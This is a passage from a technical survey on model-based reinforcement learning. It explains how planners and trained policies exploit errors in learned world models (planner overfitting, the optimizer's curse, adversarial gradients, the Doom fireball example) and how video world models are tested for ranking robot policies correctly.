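Q^π gives the true value of taking each action in each state and following π afterwards, Q̂^π gives the model's estimates of those values, and V^π gives the true value of each next state. The inverse matrix contains the policy's discounted visit counts in the model. An error in a transition therefore contributes to the value error in proportion to how often the policy makes that transition in the model, after discounting, and only if it moves probability between states of different value.

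In the maze, suppose again that the wall is one step from the start. The wall policy pushes against the wall once in the model, with a discounted visit count of 0.9. The model then puts the agent in the cell beyond the wall, whose real value under this policy is 0.9, but in the real maze the agent stays in a cell worth 0. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.729, which is the whole error for the wall policy. The corridor policy never pushes against the wall, so the model's estimate of its value has no error.

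This suggests measuring δ only over the states and actions that the policies under comparison reach in the model. The overlap argument still works, since it uses the error only where the two processes coincide. An engineer can identify these states and actions by running the model. Measuring the error there is harder, because it requires real data for the same states and actions, and planning may lead to ones with little data.

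Kearns and Singh dealt with this by requiring the model to be accurate in only part of the environment. Their algorithm marks a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough, and merges all other states into a single state with zero reward that the agent can never leave. The lemma then has to hold only for the known states. They proved that at any time, either some policy that is nearly optimal in the full environment achieves its return within the known states, or some policy has a good chance of leaving them soon. In the second case, the agent leaves and collects data about a new state. This method needs a lot of data. The number of visits required for a state to become known grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε requires 16 times as many visits.

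Another option is to let the planning horizon vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets each state's horizon based on the largest cumulative model error around it, which the agent learns from experience. In the paper's experiments, this method learned policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

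### Shorter horizons against overfitted plans

Practitioners often shorten the planning horizon to save computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a shorter horizon can also produce better policies when the model is learned from limited data. They lowered the planner's discount factor but didn't change the one that defines the task.

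Jiang and colleagues explain this by treating planning as a form of model fitting. In supervised learning, a very flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new data, which is called overfitting. A planner that chooses among many policies can likewise pick one that looks good because of errors in its transition model. They measured the planner's flexibility by the number of policies that would be optimal under at least one possible transition model, with the rewards held fixed. At a planning discount of 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the planner takes the highest immediate reward. Raising the discount never removes a policy from this set. When the discount is close to 1 and some state offers less than the highest reward, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic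 policies.

Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set of those optimal under some transition model, and the proof uses a slowed-down environment. Suppose a policy is optimal under some transition model with a discount factor of 0.5. Change the model so that nothing happens with probability 8/9 at each step, and raise the discount factor to 0.9. Rewards now take longer to reach, which exactly offsets the higher discount factor, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and the same policy is still optimal. The blended model in the three-state problem had the opposite effect because its random jumps acted like a lower discount factor.

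Let h′ be the planner's effective horizon. If the data contain n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss is at most

(h − h′) + 2h′² √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/p) / (2n) )

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the planning discount. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards and the second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model. A longer planning horizon lowers the first and raises the second, and more data reduce only the second.

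A limit of the same form follows from the tight simulation lemma if 2B, calculated at h′, replaces the second term. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, planning at the full horizon of 100 gives a limit of 99.5, hardly better than no guarantee. The lowest limit, about 82, occurs at a planning horizon of about 40. Planning only to the safe horizon for ε = 1, which is 11 steps, gives a limit of 91 because the planner ignores so much of the task. Theorem 2 therefore cannot by itself determine how far ahead a planner should look, because it compares policies at a single discount factor, and lowering the planner's discount factor doesn't change the task.

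Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, and they fitted each model to between 5 and 50 rollouts of 10 random actions each. As the planning discount rose, the chosen policies kept improving in the model, but beyond some point they got worse in the true environment. The best planning discount was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They also chose the discount by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and evaluating the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size.

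The loss from planning over a shorter horizon also depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) called behaviour that exploits model errors "planner overfitting". They generalised the two-term bound to any restricted set of policies. The planner's loss is at most the loss from excluding better policies, plus twice the largest error in value among the remaining policies. Adding policies never raises the first term and never lowers the second.

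They tested two other restrictions. In the first, the planner had to assume it would take a random action with some fixed probability, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to one particular error. On the same kind of random problems, a moderate probability worked best, and the best probability fell as the data increased. The results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may work by shortening the effective horizon, since they make distant states harder to predict.

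The other restriction limited the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The researchers fitted a neural-network model to 40,000 recorded episodes, then used it to train policies with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Reward in the model kept rising with policy size, but reward in the actual environment fell beyond about 250 units.

These experiments support restricting the planner more strongly than the bounds do. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that, for their random problems, the bound of Jiang and colleagues favours an intermediate discount only with between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples per state and action. In the experiments, intermediate discounts performed best with a few dozen short rollouts.

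A shorter horizon does not protect against a model error that yields reward quickly. In the maze, lowering the discount factor γ strengthens the mistaken preference for the wall route. That route saves four steps in the model, so it looks about 1.5 times as good as the corridors at γ = 0.9 and 16 times as good at γ = 0.5.

### What good performance implies about the model

An accurate model guarantees a small loss, but an agent can also have a small loss on a single task with an inaccurate model, as the earlier "inflated" model shows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents that perform well on many different goals must have an accurate model, even if nobody gave them an explicit one.

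Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Let f be the agent's failure rate, meaning that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P to within

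√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose an action might lead to a certain state. The agent can succeed either by making this transition happen at most k times in a series of attempts or by making it happen more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. Repeating the test with different values of k reveals roughly what transition probability the agent's behaviour implies, without access to its internal workings.

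When P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value at n = 51 and within 0.05 at n = 201. If the agent achieves only half of the best possible success rate, the estimate is still within 0.14 at n = 51. So even a mediocre agent must encode a lot about its environment if it can pursue long sequences of goals.

Rare transitions are an exception. For P = 0.001 and n = 51, the error limit for a perfect agent is 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent's world model may omit the transition entirely. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are also an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without encoding anything about the transition probabilities.

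An experiment also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals that the agent could handle.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. It also does not guarantee that the implicit model is safe to plan with. If the model's probabilities for one transition with two outcomes are off by 0.1, then δ is at least 0.1, and for ε = 1 the safe horizon is at most about 4 steps.

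## How planners and learning algorithms find a model's errors

Nearly every imperfect model ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order. A planner that picked policies at random would seldom lose much from these errors, but real planners search for the policy with the highest predicted value. A prediction can be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates its value, and a wider search finds more policies of both kinds.

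### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average, so choosing that option means overestimating its value by 0.85 on average.

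The same calculation works for any number of plans n. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal number is below x, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x. All n errors are below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, so the largest error has the mean

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as a special case. A journal article, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximates it as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. With n as the number of plans, the formula implies that the model overrates the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The figure is 2.0 for 30 plans and 4.9 for a million.

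If one more plan is added that is truly better than the other 1,000 by 2 standard deviations, its estimate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. It is chosen only if its estimate exceeds the highest of the others, which has a mean of 3.24 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The difference between the two has a mean of −1.24 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.35²) = 1.06. The better plan is therefore chosen with probability Φ(−1.24/1.06) ≈ 0.12, or about one time in eight.

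The curse is weaker when there are few options and their true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of 1 standard deviation, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.05 in the second case because of a simulation error.

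Plans evaluated in the same world model don't have independent errors, because many of them pass through the same states. Suppose the errors of any two plans have a correlation of ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part that all plans share, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it has no effect on the choice and is zero on average. The expected overrating falls to 3.24 × √(1 − ρ), and the better plan wins more often:

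| Correlation ρ | Overrating of the best-looking of 1,000 equal plans | Chance of picking a plan better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | over 99% |

This table assumes that all errors are equally large on average. If some plans have larger errors than others, the search is more likely to pick those plans. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally good plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest error among those ten is 7.7 on average, and the search picks one of the ten about 95% of the time. In a world model, the plans with large errors are mostly those that go outside the training data.

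### Leaving the training data

A second model trained on separate data would expose a model's errors if they were pure noise, because it would be unlikely to overrate the same plan. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how this check can fail. The usual precautions against overfitting bias a model's predictions towards simple patterns. This bias may be small on data like the training data but large on the decisions that a new policy makes, and a second model trained in the same way has the same bias.

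Suppose an agency assigns refugees to cities and wants as many as possible to find work. In city B, 60% of refugees find work, but only 20% of those with a certain background do. The agency has sent hardly anyone with that background to B, so two models trained on separate halves of its records both predict a rate of about 55% for the group there. The agency has plenty of data on city A, where the group's true rate is 50%. It chooses B based on the first model's predictions, and the second model's predictions support the choice. Employment in the group falls from 50% to 20%.

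Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee assignment in a setting where no policy could do better than random placement. A standard method that learns a policy and evaluates it with a model still estimated an employment gain of about 60%. Published studies of the real problem report gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains are false, and one of the research teams has since obtained promising preliminary estimates without a model. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its benefit. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the benefit, and 35 of those had used the same model to choose the policy.

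Refugee assignment is a single decision, but a world model's rollout has many steps, and errors also compound across them because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. One wrong prediction can put the rollout in a state slightly outside the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

Training a policy in the model creates a feedback loop. Suppose the model overrates half of the unfamiliar states and underrates the other half, so that its average error is zero. As the policy improves in the model, it visits more of the overrated states and fewer of the underrated ones, so the average error over the states it visits becomes positive. Each update can also take the policy further from the states covered by the training data. If the agent then collects new real data, it visits the overrated states, and training the model on that data can correct those errors.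 The agent has no reason to visit the underrated states, so the errors there may last.

*Dream-MPC* offers some evidence that unfamiliar states and low returns occur together. On the simulated running dog, five networks estimated the value of each state and action. When their estimates differed more during an episode, which is a common sign of scarce data, the dog tended to earn less reward. The rank correlation was −0.93 when the trained policy acted alone and −0.80 when the Dream-MPC planner adjusted its actions. However, a dog that stumbles for any reason will earn little and end up in unusual positions, so the correlation doesn't show that the unfamiliar states caused the low returns.

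### Following the gradient

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a small change to any input would change the output. Gradient planning uses this to adjust all the actions in a plan at once, in the direction that improves the predicted outcome fastest. The same calculation can find inputs that fool the network, called adversarial examples. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign the wrong label.

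The effect is strong because networks have many inputs. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If every input changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the output moves by about 0.01. If each input instead changes in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up and the output moves by 1. The gradient contains all 10,000 signs, which a random search would almost never find.

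Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, ran into this problem while building a planner called GRASP. Most planners choose only the actions and let the model work out the states one after another. GRASP also treats the states along the way as unknowns. Its starting point is to minimise

Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

where F is the world model, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, and the first and last states are fixed at the start and the goal. The sum is zero when each state is exactly what the model predicts from the one before. The planner can compute all the terms in parallel and avoids differentiating through a long chain of predictions.

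The drawback is that the planner can now edit the states. In these experiments, a state is a long list of numbers that a vision network computes from a camera image. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal, changed them slightly along the gradient, and set the action to zero. The model then predicted that the next state would be the goal. This happened even with states in the training distribution, so a planner can find a serious error close to the data.

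GRASP blocks this by treating sₜ as a constant when it differentiates F(sₜ, aₜ). It can still adjust the action and move sₜ₊₁ towards the model's prediction, but it can't alter sₜ to change that prediction. With this change alone, nothing would pull the plan towards the goal, so GRASP adds a second term that penalises the distance between each one-step prediction and the goal. It also adds random noise to the states, which helps it abandon bad plans such as a straight line through a barrier.

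Psenka and colleagues proved that if a differentiable loss doesn't use the state gradients, its minima are not guaranteed to be plans that are possible under the model. Because GRASP blocks these gradients, it runs the whole plan through the model after every 100 iterations and takes 25 ordinary gradient steps on the actions. On a 40-step task called Push-T, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials, compared with 46.6% when the state gradients were left on and 1.6% without the ordinary steps.

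In these figures, a plan succeeds if it reaches the goal in the learned model. Blocking the state gradients produces more plans that work when the model runs them from start to finish, but the figures don't measure whether those plans would work in the real environment. The planner can also exploit errors through the action gradients, which it still uses.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues ran each plan in both the learned model and the true simulator. They then subtracted the final distance to the goal in the model from the distance in the simulator. On 50 maze tasks, this gap grew as gradient planning continued. The plans kept improving in the model but not in the simulator. The cross-entropy method, a sampling search like the one in PETS, left almost no gap.

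Agrawal and colleagues suggest two explanations. Gradient steps may lead smoothly out of the training data, or the model's predictions may vary so unevenly with the actions that the planner gets stuck at false optima. To test the first, they ran the gradient planner's own plans in the simulator and trained the model further on the results. The gap did not shrink. Success rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but did not improve on two other tasks. Adversarial training, which smooths the model's response to small changes in its inputs, did reduce the gap.

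They conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause. This fits the GRASP experiment, where the misleading inputs were right next to ordinary states. More rounds of data collection, or a different way of training on the new data, might still have worked better.

### Fireballs in a simulated Doom

In the classic demonstration of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot across a room in the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task. The policy was a linear function with only 1,088 parameters. The algorithm tested variations of it in the world model and used the best ones to generate new ones.

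The model predicts a probability distribution over the next frame, made up of several bell curves. One might represent a monster shooting and another the monster holding its fire. A setting called the temperature controls how random the model's samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and then ran them 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
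|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent got a nearly perfect score in the model and did slightly worse than random actions in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10 (the first row), the model never switches to the bell curve in which a fireball forms, so the monsters don't shoot no matter what the agent does. Almost every policy therefore gets close to the maximum score without needing much of a trick. The model is nearly trivial in the sense defined earlier, and evolution has little basis for selecting one policy over another.

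In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent that learned to stop the monsters from shooting could also make a fireball disappear as it was forming. The policy's inputs included the model's hidden state, the numbers it uses to keep track of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and think this access made such tricks easier to find.

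Added randomness helped partly because it brought the fireballs back and partly because it made tricks unreliable. A trick that depends on ten predicted events in a row works 90% of the time if each event has a probability of 0.99, but only 11% of the time if each has a probability of 0.8. Dodging suffers less, because the agent can react to the fireballs wherever they are. Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the agent learns less, as the last temperature in the table shows.

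The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the model, where fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Its real score was 224 higher than that of the policy trained at 1.00, a gap of about three standard errors, so luck in the 100 test runs is an unlikely explanation. But finding the best temperature required testing in the real game, because the policy trained at 0.10 scored highest in the model and lowest in the real game.

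### Imagined and real returns in newer systems

*Dream-MPC* reports a much smaller difference between model and reality. Its planner starts with the actions a trained policy suggests, makes five slightly different versions, improves each with one gradient step, and acts on the best. On Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a single motor has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted returns were close to the actual ones across three training runs with ten test episodes each.

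The paper takes this as a sign that the policy may not be exploiting the model and suggests two reasons. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, which gives errors little time to build up, and it replanned from a real state at every step. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them separately. The result is informative because the model's overrating should show up most clearly in the plans the planner chooses. Like any record of chosen plans, it can't show which plans the model underrated.

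Acrobot Swingup is also a small problem, with one action and six numbers describing the state. On the running dog task, which has 38 actions and 223 numbers describing the state, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. On some tasks, the Dream-MPC planner performed worse when it looked further ahead or took more gradient steps. The paper suggests that the model may be inaccurate beyond the number of steps it was trained to predict.

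### How hard each method presses on the model

Random search exploits a model mainly by trying many candidates, but adding more soon makes little difference. If the model's errors are independent and have equal spread, the top score among 512 equally good candidates is 3.0 standard deviations too high, and trying 2,000 times as many adds less than 2 more. Random changes to a plan are also unlikely to produce the exact combination of inputs that makes a network's prediction wrong. They do find broad errors, such as the missing wall in Aguilar Martín's cart problem, which any sustained push to the right would reach.

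Gradient planning can also find narrow errors, but how many depends on where it starts and how long it runs. Agrawal and colleagues started from random actions and took many steps. Dream-MPC takes one step from a plan that is already reasonable under a trained policy. With TD-MPC2's model, it needs 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces. *Dream-MPC* suggests that staying near the policy's actions makes its planner less sensitive to model errors. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, even though Agrawal and colleagues found a growing gap and *Dream-MPC* found a small one.

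Gradients also become less useful as the planning horizon grows. On a simple pendulum task, *Dream-MPC* found that the variance of gradients grew much faster with the horizon in a learned model than in the true simulator. For an earlier gradient planner, the useful signal dropped sharply beyond ten steps.

Policy training optimizes against the model for longest, because the policy keeps what it has learned through every update against the same model. A planner that replans at every step discards most of its old plan and has to find an exploit again from the new state. The Doom agent learned to exploit its model without gradients and with a very small policy. Giving the policy more parameters can make exploitation worse, as Arumugam and colleagues found in Lunar Lander.

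A planner can tailor each sequence of actions to one particular error, but a policy can't, because it has to use the same parameters in every state. Training favours errors that the policy can exploit repeatedly, such as one that lets the agent put out fireballs by moving in a certain way.

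## Testing whether world models rank policies correctly

Robotics researchers now check directly whether a world model ranks policies correctly. They measure the success rates of several finished policies on real robots and in the model, then compare the two rankings. A success rate is a value in the sense used so far, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and no discounting. If two policies swap places between the rankings, and the swap isn't due to chance, they form a value inversion.

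Evaluating policies in a world model is meant to reduce the need for real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation of OpenVLA, an openly released robot policy, that took 2,500 real rollouts and 100 hours of human work.

### Running and judging the trials

The world models in these tests predict video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given sequence of movements. A trial starts from real camera images. The policy chooses its actions, the model generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose again.

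In this closed loop, an error in one image can change every later action. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a bowl losing its shape within seconds as a model keeps predicting from its own output. Choromanski and colleagues limited their rollouts to 8 seconds.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions each policy took in the reference environment and replayed them in the model, rather than having the policy choose actions inside the model. This tests whether the model predicts the right outcome for given actions, but not how a policy would react to the model's images.

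A person or an AI model then has to judge whether the robot in the video succeeded. Choromanski and colleagues used human judges, as did Li and colleagues, whose judges didn't know which model or policy each video came from. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it three frames per rollout. When they tested it on 48 recordings of real robots, it labelled all 24 successes correctly but also labelled 6 of the 24 failures as successes.

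Ma and colleagues had people score each rollout from 0 to 3 and trained an AI judge to do the same. On more than 5,000 videos, the AI judge matched the human score 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. Judges who are one point apart may still disagree about whether the world model got the outcome right, because a score of 2 means the right outcome in a flawed video and a score of 1 means the wrong outcome in a good one.

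### Three measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks by predicted and real success rate, so it ignores the size of the gaps between policies.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also looks for mistakes in the order, but weights each one by the real difference between the two policies. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and R̂ᵢ the predicted one. The violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if exactly one of the statements Rᵢ < Rⱼ and R̂ᵢ < R̂ⱼ is true, and 0 otherwise. For n policies,

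MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

The formula takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over the policies. A score of 0 is best.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 80%, 50% and 40% of the time on real robots, and four models predict the following:

| Model | Predicted for A, B, C | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40%, 10%, 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps B and C | 60%, 20%, 30% | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
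| Swaps A and B | 50%, 60%, 30% | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Flat | 50%, 50%, 50% | undefined | undefined | 0.23 |

In the second row, A has no violation, while B and C each have one of 0.1, so MMRV is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07. Spearman's correlation is the same for both swaps, but MMRV is three times as high when the model swaps A and B, because choosing B over A lowers real success by 30 points, while choosing C over B lowers it by 10.

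The flat model gets the worst score of the four because, when a model ties two policies, the formula counts a violation for the one that is worse in reality. A model that ties all policies still counts as unexploitable.

MMRV also differs from ε-exploitability in that it uses only the real gap, while ε-exploitability requires a gap larger than ε under both the real dynamics and the model. If the second model had predicted 29% and 30% for B and C, its MMRV would still be 0.07, but the pair would no longer be 0.05-exploitable. MMRV is the better guide for a team that deploys whichever policy ranks first, since misranking two policies by a small predicted margin does as much harm as misranking them by a large one. The predicted gap matters to a team that runs extra real trials whenever the model gives two policies similar scores.

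A low MMRV is informative only if the policies perform differently in the real environment. If their real success rates all lie within 10 percentage points of each other, MMRV cannot exceed 0.1, even for a world model that ranks them in reverse order.

### How closely predictions match

Choromanski and colleagues compared eight variants of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The world model ranked the variants accurately. Its predicted success rates were strongly linearly correlated with the real ones but consistently too low.

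The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to the starting images, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the policy that had done best in the ordinary scenes, the model's ranking of these changes by difficulty had an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. These figures compare test conditions for a single policy, so they don't measure how well the model ranks policies. The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. The model's predictions tracked the real results well for new backgrounds and added toys. Every policy did badly when the objects to pick up were unfamiliar, which made the policies hard to tell apart.

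Li and colleagues tested four policies on three two-handed tasks, with ordinary and altered surface textures and ten starting scenes for each combination, for a total of 24 groups of ten episodes. They used a physics simulator, RoboTwin, as the reference rather than a real robot. The average error in a group's success rate was 12.92 percentage points for an existing world model, Ctrl-World, and 7.08 for their own model, DreamTrue. One episode changes a group's rate by 10 points, so DreamTrue's average error is equivalent to less than one wrong outcome per group. The rank correlation was 0.850 for Ctrl-World and 0.937 for DreamTrue.

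These correlations cover all 24 groups together, so they reflect differences between tasks as well as differences between policies. A world model could have a high correlation by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it ranked the policies poorly within each task.

### Octo above OpenVLA

Scardecchia and Yang found a case in which a world model reflected which tasks were hard but did not rank the policies correctly. They followed WorldGym, a testing protocol by Quevedo and colleagues. Three policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, attempted 17 tasks in the model, with ten starting images per task and three attempts per image. Scardecchia and Yang took the real success rates from the earlier evaluation of OpenVLA.

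Their world models, like most video models, predict images in compressed form. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent, the model predicts the next latent, and a decoder turns that prediction into an image. Each prediction starts as random noise, which the model removes over several sampling steps. Using fewer steps saves computing time but usually makes the images worse.

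The study compared five versions. In three of them, the encoder had learned only to compress images so that the decoder could reconstruct them. The other two added a second training goal that linked successive latents. One version had to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action, and the other had to infer the action from two successive latents. Scardecchia and Yang then calculated the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success over all 51 pairs of a policy and a task:

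| Training of the latents | 10 sampling steps | 2 sampling steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (baseline) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, no extra training on robot video | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, decoder also sees an earlier image | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Inferring the action | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Predicting the next latent | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The drop came from how the model ranked the policies against each other. Within each policy, the baseline predicted which tasks were hard about as well as before, with the correlation across tasks going from 0.40 to 0.43 for OpenVLA and from 0.58 to 0.57 for Octo. But with two steps, all three reconstruction-only versions ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on real robots. Both versions with the added training goal ranked all three policies in their real order.

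Reducing the number of steps changed the distribution of the next image, and therefore the transition model, even though the network's weights stayed the same. A team that tests a model with ten steps and then runs it with two to save time would have to test it again.

The experiment doesn't establish why Octo gained. One possibility is that the policies differ in how well they cope with degraded images, since each policy acts on the images the model generates. The study also used only one training run per version, and its error estimates account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. The advantage of latent prediction over the baseline was statistically significant at two steps (p < 0.001) but not at ten (p = 0.076).

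### Video quality as a substitute

Video quality can be a misleading guide to how accurately a world model evaluates policies, though measuring it takes less work than running policies on robots. At two steps, the version that inferred actions produced images closer to the real ones than the version that predicted latents did, but its success rates matched the real ones less closely.

Ma and colleagues examined this on a larger scale with 324,000 short rollout segments from over 100 teams in a public competition. They chained the segments into full episodes and compared automatic quality measures with the human scores from 0 to 3. A measure of whether the main objects keep their appearance correlated with the human scores at 0.88. Background stability correlated at −0.45, because a model that ignores every action and outputs a frozen picture keeps the background perfectly stable. An AI judge's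 ratings of physical contact correlated at −0.11.

The paper's headline figure, a 14.9% improvement over a strong general-purpose video model, is an average of six such quality measures and does not measure agreement with real robots. One of the six had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores. Closed-loop tests on four tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries, are more relevant evidence. In these tests, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of several competition entries, which often overestimated success.

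### Imagined success on failed grasps

Overestimation is common because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few missed grasps may show the object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it. Before its final stage of training, DreamTrue reproduced recorded videos more accurately than a rival model, GE-Sim 2.0. But when Li and colleagues altered the recorded movements, human judges found implausible interactions in 48% of DreamTrue's videos and 7.5% of GE-Sim 2.0's. Further training on altered movements, guided by a learned detector of such defects, reduced DreamTrue's rate to 6.25%.

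Imagined success doesn't necessarily upset a ranking. Let p be a policy's real success rate, f the probability that the model turns a real failure into a success, and m the probability that it turns a real success into a failure. Then

predicted success rate = f + (1 − f − m)p

A world model can turn a fraction f of real failures into successes and a fraction m of real successes into failures. If f and m are the same for all policies and add up to less than 1, the predicted success rate rises with the real rate p, so the model ranks the policies correctly. However, the gaps between policies shrink, which makes them harder to detect. In the RoboTwin test, Ctrl-World turned 26 of 144 failures into successes and 13 of 96 successes into failures, so f = 0.18 and m = 0.14. At those rates, a real gap of 10 points would appear as about 7.

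The model can rank policies in the wrong order when f depends on how a policy fails. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise reaches for the wrong object, and the model predicts these failures correctly. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise narrowly misses the right object, but the model predicts successful grasps for half of these misses. The model then predicts a success rate of 50% for A and 70% for B.

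Error rates appear to vary between groups. If f and m were the same in every group, the line relating Ctrl-World's predictions to the true rates across the 24 groups would have a slope of about 0.68, but the fitted slope was 0.92. A model with a small average bias can still make many errors. DreamTrue's predictions were only 0.42 points too high on average because its 12 false successes nearly cancelled its 11 false failures.

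The bias also matters for safety tests. Choromanski and colleagues used the Veo model to search for scenes in which a policy would act dangerously, and found one in which the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. They reproduced the behaviour on a real robot with props. Checking predicted dangers on a real robot catches false alarms, but it can't reveal dangers the model failed to predict.

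### Few policies and few trials

Three policies can be ranked in six possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in six. Eight policies have 40,320 possible orders, which makes the Veo test much more demanding in this respect. But its eight policies were variants of one design. If they fail in similar ways, the world model's errors affect them all alike and largely cancel out when the policies are compared. OpenVLA and Octo are separate designs, and errors are less likely to cancel out in a comparison between such policies.

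Chance alone can also produce reversals. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 55% and 45%. With 80 independent trials each, the worse policy scores higher about one time in ten, and with 10 trials each, about one time in four. For the same number of trials, real results are as uncertain as simulated ones, so even a perfect model would sometimes appear to rank two policies incorrectly.

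### Policies optimised against the model

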